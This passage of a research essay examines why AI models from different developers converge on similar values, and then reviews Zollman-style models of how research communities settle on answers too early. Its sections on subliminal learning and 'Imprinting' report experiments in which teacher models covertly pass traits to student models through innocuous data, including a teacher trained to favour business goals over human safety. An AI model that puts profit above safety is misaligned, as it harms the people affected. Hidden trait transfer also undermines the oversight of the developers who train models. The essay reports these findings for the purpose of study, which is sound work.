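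| Target value | One model, usual sampling | 21 models, usual sampling | One model, negatively correlated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

Candidate answers from 21 models were barely more useful than answers from one. The researchers tried four training methods on both Llama models for each of the four values, and negatively correlated sampling did best in 31 of the 32 combinations. The exception was steering the smaller model towards survival values with examples in its prompt, which gave a win rate of only 43%. GPT-4o both labelled the data and graded the results, so these figures measure how well a model can learn to match GPT-4o's labels for a value, and people who hold that value might not prefer the new answers.

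These experiments help explain why models stay alike, but not where the likeness came from. A developer could hire its own annotators, share no data and still end up close to its competitors, because its candidate answers came from a model that already leaned the same way.

### The same preference data on different base models

Christian and colleagues found that identical preference data was not enough to give reward models built on different base models the same values. They also measured how far the data narrowed the difference.

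The researchers started with ten existing reward models, built on Llama or Gemma. They used 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half about the best thing and half about the worst, and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. They then compared how the models ranked 263 words that experts had linked either to agency, such as "success" and "skills", or to communion, such as "love" and "friends".

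The Llama-based models favoured agency as the best thing more than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models favoured communion more. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which the researchers call a medium effect. They were clearer among the top-scoring words, which matter most when a reward model guides training. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for a Gemma-based model included five about communion and none about agency, while those for a Llama-based model included 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency.

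These ten models also differed in their training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma model, using the same data and settings for both. The data was either the Skywork set or between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback.

With the Skywork data, the gap between the two models narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Each model moved towards the other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and lowered them for "decision". The choice of dataset made little difference to the final gap, but the amount of data did. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to bring the two models close together.

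Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion more strongly than Gemma-based ones, and they still differed from both other families after training on 100,000 pairs. Another group's Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models still differed widely after more than 630,000 pairs. That group's training method preserves the base model's ability to write text, and may also have preserved its leanings.

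Sharing a preference dataset therefore brings two models' values closer together but does not by itself make them the same. The effect grows with the amount of data shared. Several open datasets are large enough for it to matter in practice, but a small one such as HelpSteer2 would probably make little difference.

Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the underlying language models. Even before being trained as assistants, Llama gave relatively higher probability to agency words and Gemma to communion words. They also compared "Freedom" with "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-trained Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. In every pairing, the Llama model leaned further towards "Freedom" than the Gemma model, and the difference mostly grew with model size. They report that Murthy and colleagues also found, independently, that differences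 between base models narrowed during training but did not disappear.

One-word answers are a limited measure of values, because a reward model that scores "love" highly may not lead to a chatbot that advises people to save their friendships. Google makes both Gemma and Gemini, yet the Gemini model that Chen and colleagues tested on Reddit dilemmas gave connection the lowest priority.

### Fine-tuning has a larger effect

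The effect of shared data is clearer in supervised fine-tuning. Bhatia and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen base models on two public datasets, WildChat and Alpaca, and tracked the models' stances on 550 questions about 11 topics. WildChat contains real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, while Alpaca contains synthetic examples of everyday tasks.

Training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, and the model reached this level within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised that probability by only 1 point, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. The Qwen models also gave more neutral answers after WildChat and more supportive ones after Alpaca.

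Bhatia and colleagues suspect that WildChat made the models neutral because GPT-3.5 tended to refuse or avoid taking sides. If so, OpenAI's caution spread through a public dataset to models that Meta and Alibaba had pretrained. The third premise requires this kind of effect.

Preference training on UltraFeedback had much less effect, though the researchers' phrase "minimal to no" understates some of the changes. SimPO, a simplified relative of DPO, raised the probability of supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. Most changes were much smaller. The researchers found that the better and worse answers in these datasets usually take the same stance and differ only in style or tone, which probably explains the small changes, since such pairs contain little information about values.

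Researchers tested this explanation by making a dataset of 9,453 requests, each with one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it. When they marked the supportive answers as better, the Llama model's support for immigration rose by 53 points with DPO and 15 points with SimPO, but did not change with PPO, the classic reinforcement learning method. The starting model and the data were the same each time, so two developers who download the same dataset could end up with models that have different values only because they use different algorithms. PPO allowed larger changes when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weaker.

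Liu and colleagues tested convergence directly by comparing fine-tuning with preference training. They first fine-tuned 11 copies of the same Llama base model to have different political leanings. On questions where most Democrats and most Republicans disagreed, the copies ranged from never giving the Democratic answer to giving it 99% of the time. The researchers then trained all 11 copies on the same data, which contained equal numbers of Democratic and Republican answers.

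Different models became alike when they shared fine-tuning data, but not when they shared preference data. After a second round of supervised fine-tuning, all the copies were roughly balanced. After DPO, they stayed close to where they had started, and the most extreme copies returned to the middle only with a clear majority of opposing answers.

This test was easier than one with models from separate developers, because all 11 copies had the same pretraining. The test questions also covered the same issues as the training data, in different words. Still, the result suggests that a search for the source of a shared value should start with who wrote the example answers used in fine-tuning.

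### What base models already have in common

Some of the likeness may come from pretraining. Fortier, Chen and West (*Is Convergence Inevitable?*, 2026) followed four of Ai2's OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models through training, using the 100 requests from the Artificial Hivemind study. After supervised fine-tuning, each model's repeated answers to most requests had an average similarity above 0.7. Preference training and reinforcement learning added little. These results measure repetition within one model, but they are consistent with the One-Word Census, where base models already favoured many of the answers that fine-tuned models gave most often.

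Fortier and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning creates these favourites or only brings them out. They fine-tuned a Llama base model on 950 general examples, plus 30 that showed how to lay out a metaphor. The 30 examples did not cover the five test topics, and they avoided the images the model was likely to use for them. The model still settled on a preferred image for time, nostalgia, doubt and language, though its metaphors for hope were more varied.

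Next, they trained new versions of the model with one extra metaphor for each topic. When the metaphor used the model's most common image, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of answers. When it used the model's sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12% of answers. Metaphors about food had no effect. After training on an example that compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers and never to a sandwich.

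Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a model's favourites but cannot introduce new ones. A further test weakens this conclusion, because the model learned an implausible metaphor for time when the training data contained five to seven copies of it. Commercial fine-tuning datasets are far larger and could repeat the same leaning thousands of times. The experiment also covered only one base model and five topics, and results might differ for other kinds of request.

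The conclusion matters less for values than for metaphors. A base model almost never compares time to a sandwich, but it can already produce answers for and against immigration, or for and against leaving a secure job. Fine-tuning only has to make one of these answers more likely. That may be why Bhatia and colleagues could shift their models' stances so easily.

The researchers also tested three base models without any fine-tuning. They started each text with the chatbot-style opening "Sure! Happy to help" and let the model complete a metaphor. The table shows each model's most common image and how often it appeared.

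| Topic | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | OLMo 3 (Ai2) | Qwen3 (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

All three models had the same favourite image for doubt and for language, and their images for hope were closely related. Developers' models are therefore somewhat alike before anyone applies preference data. But base models also differ, as they did for time and nostalgia. This mix of likeness and difference is why Christian and colleagues could find lasting differences between base models while Fortier and colleagues found likeness.

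Pretraining can also involve sharing between developers. Qwen needed less prompting than the other two models before its metaphors became repetitive, and Fortier and colleagues think its pretraining data may have included more assistant-style examples. If another developer's chatbot wrote those examples, some of the likeness between base models comes from copying.

### Traits hidden in a teacher's output

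In distillation, a student model can also pick up traits from text that seems to have nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, explain the usual experiment:

1. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random numbers.
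3. The researchers remove any output that contains something other than numbers.
4. They fine-tune a student on the remaining sequences without telling it anything about cats.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student may then choose cats much more often. Cloud and colleagues found that this largely required the teacher and student to share a base model. The leading developers pretrain their own base models, so if this condition holds, subliminal learning could spread values among the many models that smaller developers build on Llama or Qwen, but would rarely spread them from Claude to Kimi.

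One explanation is that different models represent the same trait in different ways. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a test using steering vectors, which are patterns in a model's internal activity associated with a trait. Adding the right vector to a model makes it better at predicting text from a teacher model with that trait. This worked between two variants of OLMo 3, though less well for number sequences than for ordinary text, and did not work between different model families.

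Later experiments disagree about whether subliminal learning can ever cross between families:

- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a small effect. A Qwen model and a Llama model trained on the same million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student did so in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training.
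- *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer in every pairing its researchers tried, including in both directions between two model families, Pythia and OLMo. These models had at most about a billion parameters, and the two families divide text into tokens in similar ways.
- *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports no transfer to a different base model. The trait was a skill, counting letters. A student with the same base model as its teacher gained up to 32.5 percentage points and reached 59.8% accuracy. A student with a different base model reached 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control.

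Even with a shared base model, the effect depends on how the student is trained and prompted. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they retrained all of the student's parameters. It appeared only with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, and only for some sizes of add-on. One student chose wolves in 50% of its answers when the test included the same system prompt as training, and in 13% when the system prompt was empty. Values are therefore unlikely to spread between the largest developers through meaningless data such as number sequences.

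### Learning values from ordinary answers

In practice, developers distil from worked solutions and explanations. Experiments with this kind of text show that values can pass between models built on different base models.

Liu and colleagues trained Llama teacher models to agree more with one of two groups that differed in party, education or religion. The teachers then answered 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests of common sense, general knowledge and mathematics. The researchers trained student models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families only on these answers. In every comparison, the student's opinions shifted toward its teacher's, including on opinion questions the teachers had not seen in training. The effect was weakest for the Qwen student.

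Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, ran a stricter version of this test by keeping only correct answers. They trained two copies of a Qwen model to respond differently when a business goal conflicted with human safety. One copy avoided harm in 56% of test scenarios and the other in 25%. Both then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and student models with different base models were trained on the answers. The students' training data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

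The table shows how often two of these students avoided harm.

| Student | Taught by the harm-avoiding copy | Taught by the harm-accepting copy |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| IBM's Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5% | 28.1% |

The choice of teacher made more difference than the choice of student. The two students ended up 3 to 7 points apart when they had the same teacher, while two copies of the same student ended up 23 to 28 points apart when they had opposite teachers. The researchers had deliberately made the teachers very different, so the contrast would probably be smaller with two commercial models as teachers.

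The information was hard to spot in the text. Tang and Yen found that the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens at only about 2% of positions, often on ordinary words such as "how". Leaving these positions out of training cut the gap between the two Qwen2.5 students from 28 to 20 points, and the gap between the two Granite students from 23 to 10. Having another model paraphrase the answers did not remove the effect. A developer that filters out opinions, or rewrites a competitor's answers, could therefore still copy some of the competitor's values.

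The effect was weaker, however, when the teachers were Mistral models, and the Granite students of those teachers hardly differed from one another. The teachers' training also had no consistent effect on whether students refused harmful requests, so a student might copy how a teacher weighs safety against profit without copying its refusals.

Values can also pass through scores alone. In another of Tang and Yen's experiments, the students wrote every answer themselves and the teacher only scored them. Students scored by the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm 7 to 9 points less often than those scored by the harm-avoiding teacher. This is the closest of these experiments to AI feedback, but the teacher's scores reflected its probabilities for the student's words, which carry far more information than a judge's choice between two answers. Developers usually cannot get those probabilities from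 a competitor's model.

As with reward models, later training on shared preference data narrowed the differences between students but did not erase them. Tang and Yen applied the same DPO training to students of the harm-accepting teacher and students of the unmodified Qwen model. All the students became more likely to avoid harm. The gap between the two Qwen2.5 students fell only from about 15 points to 13, and the gap between the two Granite students fell from about 17 to 7.

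### Ranking the causes

Based on this evidence, the possible causes of likeness in values rank as follows, from best supported to least:

1. **Fine-tuning on answers from the same model.** Several experiments changed only these answers and found that the values of models from different families changed with them. The evidence for commercial models is much weaker, because nobody outside the companies knows how much of their training text came from competitors.
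2. **Overlapping pretraining text.** Base models from different developers share some preferences before any training as assistants. But the clearest examples are metaphors and single words, and the same base models also differ in lasting ways on some values.
3. **Candidate answers that are too alike.** There is good experimental evidence that this preserves a shared leaning, but it cannot have created one.
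4. **Shared preference data and reward models.** Large datasets bring reward models closer together, but standard preference data often changes a model's stances only a little. The effect also depends on the algorithm and the starting model.
5. **Subliminal learning from meaningless data.** This is weak or absent between most model families, and fragile within them.

The third premise is therefore plausible for text written by another developer's model, but weaker for the preference datasets that are easiest to trace.

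A single experiment could compare the main causes. Researchers would take a base model from each of four developers and train copies of it on four combinations of data, using the same training method throughout. The fine-tuning answers would come either from one shared teacher or from separate groups of people, and the preference pairs would be either shared or separate. The researchers would then give all 16 models the same dilemmas about values, each with two options, and count how often models trained on the same combination agreed.

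Suppose the models agreed on 60% of dilemmas when they shared nothing, 78% when they shared only the fine-tuning answers, and 63% when they shared only the preference pairs. The shared answers would then account for 18 percentage points of agreement and the shared pairs for 3. Repeating each training run would show how much of each difference was ordinary variation between runs.

The remaining 60% could come from chance, similar pretraining or dilemmas with one obviously sensible answer. Two models choosing at random would agree half the time, and asking people the same questions would show which dilemmas had an obvious answer. To measure the effect of pretraining, the researchers would have to train small base models on collections of text that do not overlap, including one written entirely before chatbots existed. If those models still gave the same advice about leaving a secure job, copying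 between developers could not be the reason.

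## When early agreement leads a research community astray

Early agreement does no harm if people agree on the best option. The fourth premise therefore depends on how easily a community can settle on a worse option, and on whether it would later notice the mistake. Philosophers and economists study this with simple mathematical models of people who learn partly from their own results and partly from each other's. The best-known application to science is *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. In his simulations, scientists who saw all their colleagues' results were less likely to find the truth than scientists who saw only some.

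### The ulcer story

Zollman's main historical example is peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. By the late 19th century, doctors had two rival explanations, bacteria and excess acid. In 1954, the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined stomach tissue from 1,180 people and reported no bacteria. On the usual account, the profession concluded that bacteria could not live in the stomach and spent the next three decades trying to control acid. But Palmer had used a stain that does not show the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* well. In the 1980s, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that this bacterium was the major cause of ulcers, and they later won a Nobel Prize.

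The story appeals to philosophers because nobody in it acted foolishly. Palmer's study was large, and a doctor who read it had good reason to work on acid instead of bacteria. It led the field astray because so many doctors read and believed it. If fewer had read it, some might have kept looking for bacteria and found them sooner.

This history is probably wrong, though. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, just before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those in any detail. Words containing "acid" appeared in 145. Researchers had failed to reproduce earlier claims about particular bacteria, surgeons had some success with an operation that reduced acid, and many doctors blamed stress. The search could have missed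 a livelier debate in other languages, but it suggests that researchers had mostly dropped the bacterial theory before Palmer's study appeared.

Radomski and colleagues also point out that someone is more likely to spot a mistake if it is widely read. Two researchers had already warned about the kind of stain Palmer used, in a paper that Palmer cited. There is also no obvious historical example to replace the ulcer case. Scientists usually split into camps over a disputed result rather than all abandoning a good theory at once. Dogmatism may explain other famous cases of neglect, such as continental drift, better than fast communication does. The model may still describe a real danger, but support for it has to come from the mathematics and experiments.

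### A model with two options

Zollman took the model from two economists, Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, who published it in 1998. It is a "two-armed bandit" problem, named after a slang term for slot machines, because it resembles a gambler's choice between two machines with unknown odds. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain it with doctors choosing between two drugs:

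1. Drug A is familiar and works half the time.
2. Drug B is new. It works with probability 0.5 + e or 0.5 − e, where e is a small number, and the doctors don't know which.
3. Each doctor starts with a random level of confidence that B is the better drug.
4. In each round, doctors who are more than 50% confident in B give it to a batch of patients, and the others give A.
5. The doctors see their own results and those of their neighbours in the network, and update their confidence using Bayes' rule.
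6. The simulation stops when everyone uses A or when everyone is almost certain that B is better.

The researcher running the simulation usually makes B the better drug and counts how often the doctors find this out.

The update is simple. If B is better, each patient's treatment succeeds with probability 0.5 + e and fails with probability 0.5 − e. If B is worse, these probabilities swap. Each success therefore multiplies the odds that B is better by (0.5 + e) / (0.5 − e), and each failure divides them by the same number:

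new odds = old odds × ((0.5 + e) / (0.5 − e))^(successes − failures)

Zollman set e at 0.001, so the number in the outer brackets is 0.501 / 0.499, or about 1.004. Suppose a doctor gives B to 1,000 patients and it works for 480 of them. There are 40 more failures than successes, so the odds that B is better are multiplied by about 0.85. A doctor who was 60% confident in B (odds of 1.5) drops to about 56% and keeps using it, but one who was 52% confident drops to 48% and switches to A. Any doctor who was less than about 54% confident in B before seeing these results will switch.

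A batch like this is ordinary. Even when B is better, about one batch in ten has 480 successes or fewer, and about 46% have fewer than 500. The average batch has 501 successes and 499 failures, a difference of two, but chance typically moves that difference by about 30. A doctor who starts at 50% and keeps using B would need roughly 1,150 batches, or more than a million patients, to become 99.99% sure that B is better.

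The model's doctors treat evidence rationally, but they always use the drug they currently think is better and never try the other one just to learn about it.

### How bad luck spreads

The batch with 480 successes can change only one doctor's mind if only one sees it, but if everyone sees it, every doctor who was between 50% and 54% confident in B stops using B at the same time. Those doctors would have produced the next round of evidence about B, so there is now less evidence to correct the mistake.

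Zollman gives an example with four researchers who are 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% confident that a new treatment is better than the old one. The last two test it. The treatment is better, but each gets a mildly discouraging result, which has a 40% chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. Each result multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by two-thirds.

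If all four researchers see both bad results, their confidence falls to about 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. They all then prefer the old treatment, so nobody tests the new one again. Each bad result has a 40% chance, so the chance of getting both is 16%. If the most confident researcher sees only their own result, their confidence falls to about 56% and they run another test, which may well go better.

The group can't recover from this mistake. The old treatment works equally often whether the new one is better or worse, so researchers can study the old treatment for years without learning anything about the new one they dropped.

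The opposite mistake, preferring a new treatment that is worse, corrects itself because researchers keep testing the treatment until the results change their minds. In Zollman's simulations, communities always reached the right answer when the familiar option was the better one. The only danger in this model is that people will abandon a good new option too early, and that danger depends on evidence coming only from people who use the option. If results about it arrived regardless of what people chose, one unlucky run would do much less damage.

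### Fewer links are slower but more reliable

Zollman ran 10,000 simulations for each of three kinds of network at several sizes. In a ring, each researcher sees the results of two neighbours. A wheel is a ring in which one researcher also exchanges results with everyone. In a complete network, every researcher sees all the results. The ring was the most reliable and the complete network the least. With ten researchers, those in a ring found the better option about 97% of the time, compared with about 89% in a complete network. When researchers in a complete network did find the better option, they found it much faster.

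A few people with too much influence can cause the problem, but it also occurs without them. Bala and Goyal proved that an infinitely long line of people, each watching only their immediate neighbours, always finds the better option under mild assumptions. The guarantee disappears if a small "royal family" that everyone watches joins the line. But the complete network did worse than the wheel, even though nobody in a complete network has more influence than anyone else.

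Zollman then tested every possible network of three to six people. Among the six-person networks, the best predictor of failure was density, the share of possible links that exist. Unequal influence did not predict failure. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing any one link would have split the network in two, while the five fastest were complete or nearly complete.

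A comparison of two six-person networks shows why they differ. When the new option gave disappointing results, about four times as many people changed their choice in the complete network as in the most reliable one. When only one person was still testing the new option, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it a round later. In the most reliable network, which is sparser, unlucky results reach only some people at first, and the others keep collecting evidence. Good results also spread slowly, which is why these networks take so long.

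Reducing the links between researchers helps only up to a point. A community with no links would keep its variety of opinion, but its members could not learn from one another's successes. Diversity helps only if it is transient and eventually ends in agreement.

### Strong opinions can also preserve diversity

In 2010, Zollman published a version of the model in which researchers are uncertain about the exact success rates of both options. Each researcher's starting opinion about an option works like a record of imaginary past trials. Someone who starts with two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures, then sees 480 successes in 1,000 real trials, lowers their estimate of the success rate from 50% to 48.0%. Someone who starts with 2,000 of each and sees the same results lowers theirs only to 49.6%. The second person is more stubborn, although both started with the same estimate.

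When the researchers started with weak opinions, sparse networks were again more reliable. When many of them started with very strong opinions, the order reversed, and the complete network did best. Stubborn researchers kept testing both options despite early bad luck, and because everyone shared their results, the evidence eventually persuaded them. In the ring, each researcher saw too little evidence to overcome such strong opinions, and many groups had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds. At one intermediate level of stubbornness, all three kinds of network did about equally well.

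Either limited communication or stubbornness can therefore stop a group from giving up too early, but both together can stop it from agreeing at all. Zollman counted a group as failing if it had not agreed after 10,000 rounds, which seems fair if the research is meant to choose a treatment.

### The effect appears only in difficult problems

Rosenstock and colleagues call the ring's advantage over the complete network the "Zollman effect" and tested how widely it holds. They varied drug B's success rate from 50.1% to 70%, the batch size from one to several thousand, and the community size from 4 to 100, with at least 10,000 simulations for each combination. The effect did not appear in most of this range.

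The main reason is that misleading evidence quickly becomes rare as the gap between the options grows. The table gives the chance that the better option succeeds less than half the time in one batch of 1,000 trials and in five batches combined, which is roughly what ten researchers in a complete network would see in the first round. The last column gives the ring's advantage with ten researchers.

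| True success rate of B | One batch misleads | Five pooled batches mislead | Ring's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 46% | 44% | About 8 percentage points |
| 51% | 25% | 8% | Less than 2 points |
| 52.5% | 5% | 0.02% | None found |

When B works 51% of the time, pooling results removes most of the errors, so people who share everything rarely mislead each other. When B works only 50.1% of the time, pooling five batches removes few of them, and everyone reacts to the same misleading results.

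Smaller batches made the effect stronger, because short runs of results are more often misleading. Larger communities made it weaker, because they collect more evidence in each round. With 100 researchers and B at 50.1%, the community found the better option 99.12% of the time in the complete network and 100% of the time in the ring. This took an average of 20 rounds in the complete network and 1,977 in the ring, and few communities would wait that much longer to avoid a failure rate below 1%.

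Zollman wrote that the ring beat the complete network at every setting, though by varying amounts. Rosenstock and colleagues never found the complete network beating the ring, so a tiny advantage for the ring may persist where their simulations could not detect it, but a difference that small would have no practical importance.

This narrows Zollman's result but doesn't refute it. Communities rarely need help with easy problems, and many important research questions are hard because the options are close and the evidence is noisy. But nobody knows how many real communities fall within the range where the effect occurs. Rosenstock and colleagues argue that we can't learn this from such simplified models, and that we should be somewhat less confident that the effect matters in practice.

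They also point out that limiting communication is an odd remedy, because it helps only when good evidence is scarce and works by keeping some of that evidence from people who could use it. A community could instead demand more data before dropping either option, or rely on members who keep exploring both.

Changing how people behave can reverse the result. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, people sometimes try the option they think is worse. A ring does better than a complete network if they rarely do this, but worse if they do it often enough. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner found that denser networks also do better when some members are biased and try only to persuade the others.

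However, the harm from dense networks in Zollman's model also appears in a different simulation by Angere and Olsson, in which people receive information both from the world and from each other. They suspect that adding links makes a network more sensitive to low-quality information, but they also found that density could help if people followed certain rules about what to communicate.

### When people see choices but not the reasons

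Doctors in the two-drug model see one another's results, but in many situations people see only what others chose. An investor, for example, may see a share price rising without knowing what the buyers know. Economists have studied this since 1992 with models of information cascades, in which people follow earlier choices even when their own evidence points the other way.

Zollman's *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), a handbook chapter on this field, explains cascades with a bag of red and blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private, then announce which colour they think is more common in the bag. Each person wants to answer correctly, and hears the earlier announcements but never sees anyone else's marbles.

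Suppose you are fourth in line and draw two blue marbles and one red. The three people before you all said red. The first must have drawn at least two red marbles, so your six marbles combined are either three of each colour or four red and two blue. That alone makes red the better guess. The second person's guess adds a little support for red, since someone who had drawn three blue marbles might have said blue. The third adds less, because by then a person would probably say red whatever they drew. So you say red, and the people after you never learn that you drew mostly blue.

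Suppose everyone knows that two-thirds of the marbles in a bag are one colour, either red or blue. People take turns drawing three marbles in private, returning them, and saying which colour they think is more common. If the first five people all say red, the sixth should say red even after drawing three blue marbles, and so should everyone after that. When the bag is mostly blue, the first five people will all say red about 6% of the time, and the entire group will then be wrong. If 20 people instead showed each other their marbles, they would pick the wrong colour less than 1% of the time.

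In both models, a group of rational people can settle on a wrong answer, but the remedies differ. In Zollman's two-drug model, sharing less evidence can help. In a cascade, people already share too little, because an announcement leaves out most of what the speaker knows. A community that shares conclusions without the evidence behind them risks a cascade even if its members together have plenty of evidence.

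Cascades also occur in laboratory experiments, where groups fail to make full use of the information their members receive. Contrary to the theory, some participants trust their own private evidence when they should follow the crowd, which gives useful information to the people after them. In one experiment, though, some participants followed the crowd even after receiving private evidence strong enough to justify breaking the cascade.

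### Searching among many options

Researchers often have to find good options among thousands, a difficulty that the choice between two drugs leaves out. Theorists often represent the options as a landscape in which each location is a possible solution and its height is the quality of that solution. Anyone who keeps going uphill will reach the top of a smooth landscape with one peak, but on a rugged landscape with many peaks they can get stuck on a low one, where every small step leads down.

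Copying is very useful on a smooth landscape, where any higher position leads toward the top. Consistent with this, *Mandevillian intelligence* reports that in a 2008 experiment by Mason, Jones and Goldstone, the networks that spread information fastest did best when there was only one peak. On a rugged landscape, copying can bring everyone to the same low peak before anyone has explored the rest.

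*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) tested the rugged case with 180 people trained in statistics. Participants chose which variables to include in models that predicted quantities such as a company's weekly sales. One problem had 14 possible variables, and therefore 16,384 possible models. Over 15 rounds, participants could add or remove one variable, or copy someone else's whole model.

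In each of the eight trials, two groups were given the same problem and the same starting models. Participants in one group saw the four best models from the whole group, while those in the other saw the models of four fixed neighbours. Everyone saw four models, but good ones spread faster in the first group.

In the first round, 64% of the fast group's members copied the best available model, and the group's average score was 69% better than the slow group's. But the slow group finished ahead in all eight trials, and its best model was on average 20% better. The slow group found the best possible model in four trials and the fast group in none. Members of both groups explored equally often, but the slow group tried 36% more distinct models because its members were exploring from different starting points.

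The design favoured this result in one respect, because the software undid any change that made a participant's model worse. A person working freely might accept a worse model for a while to reach a better one, which would make it easier to leave a low peak. Brackbill and Centola intended their experiment to represent settings where people face strong pressure to improve at every step, so the result may not hold where that pressure is weaker.

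### Combining separate discoveries

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) studied problems in which one discovery makes others possible. Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* reports that 144 students, in groups of six, tried to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus. Each student started with six ingredients and had 72 attempts, combining three ingredients at a time.

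Two of the 56 possible starting combinations unlocked a new ingredient, and each new ingredient led to its own series of discoveries. Both series gave better remedies at every step, but a group that pursued only one would get stuck after the third step, because further progress required combining ingredients from both.

In half of the groups, all members saw each other's remedies after each attempt. Each of the other groups was split into three pairs that mostly worked separately, with occasional visits between pairs from the 36th attempt.

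| Share of groups that found | Fully connected | Partly connected |
|---|---|---|
| The third ingredient in the first series | 50% | 91.7% |
| The third ingredient in the second series | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Both | 0% | 58.3% |

The fully connected groups did better at first, but on average they stopped improving after only 35 attempts. Once they had a good remedy, switching to the other series meant accepting much worse remedies for a while. Every partly connected group that found both of the third ingredients later combined them.

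Separation did not guarantee variety. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to follow the same series, so they had nothing new to combine when they met. The experiment also made it unrealistically easy for participants to copy one another's discoveries. Derex and Boyd note that small, isolated groups outside the laboratory can lose skills and may innovate more slowly, so the best level of contact probably lies between isolation and full connection.

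### Why some experiments disagree

Some evidence favours well-connected networks. In a 2012 experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, participants searched a rugged map for the most valuable spot, and better-connected groups did better. Zollman's chapter lists this study among those in which limiting information helped, but Derex and Boyd describe it as evidence for well-connected networks, as do Brackbill and Centola.

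Derex and Boyd attribute the conflict to the kind of landscape each experiment used. Mason and Watts let participants jump to any point on the map at any time, so one lucky guess could free a whole group from a low peak. In the remedy experiment, participants had to make other discoveries before they could reach the best solutions. If they are right, early agreement is most harmful when an abandoned approach needs long development before it can compete.

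How people use one another's work may also matter. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) found that sparse networks do better when people copy the most successful person they can see, while well-connected networks do better when people copy the most common solution among their contacts.

*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) also distinguishes copying a solution from working on one together. In its model, groups whose members only copied often did worse than people working alone. Sparse networks did better when copying dominated, but well-connected networks did better when members mainly collaborated, because they could combine different skills to find solutions that nobody would have found alone. Zollman's model therefore does not show that contact between researchers is generally bad.

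### What holds across the models

The benefit of diversity is the finding that holds up best, and sparse communication is only one way to produce diversity. Zollman concludes that models and experiments have consistently found that diverse opinions or behaviour help when a problem is difficult. A choice between options is difficult when they are nearly equal or their results vary a lot, and a search is difficult when the landscape has many peaks. People will probably solve easy problems on their own, so maintaining diversity brings little benefit there.

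Rosenstock and colleagues found that the benefit of sparse networks disappeared at most of their settings, but they agree that good research required transient diversity in all the models they discussed. A group has to keep testing an option long enough to tell whether poor results come from bad luck or from the option itself, whether it does so because its members communicate less, hold stronger opinions or deliberately explore.

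Individuals have little reason to provide this diversity themselves. Zollman describes exploration as a public good, because the person who tries an unpromising option bears the loss if it fails, while everyone benefits from what they learn. Communities may therefore explore too little even when all their members understand this. Preserving diversity also delays agreement, and some ways of doing it can divide a community into hostile camps, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the problem being studied.

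## Whether AI developers resemble the communities in these models

According to the fourth premise, developers agreed on values before anyone had properly tested the alternatives. Zollman's two-drug model shows how a community can do this without anyone being careless. The model supports the premise only if AI developers are enough like its doctors.

### Matching the parts

AI developers would be the agents in these models. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, expect only a handful of companies to lead in powerful AI and to copy what seems to work from one another. But the doctors only want to find the better drug, whereas developers also want customers, so they may settle on a value because it attracts customers, without having learned that it is better.

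For AI developers, the options would be rankings of values, or ways of training models to follow them. A developer can give freedom slightly more weight than security, twice as much, or anything in between, so its choice is often closer to searching a landscape than to picking one of two drugs.

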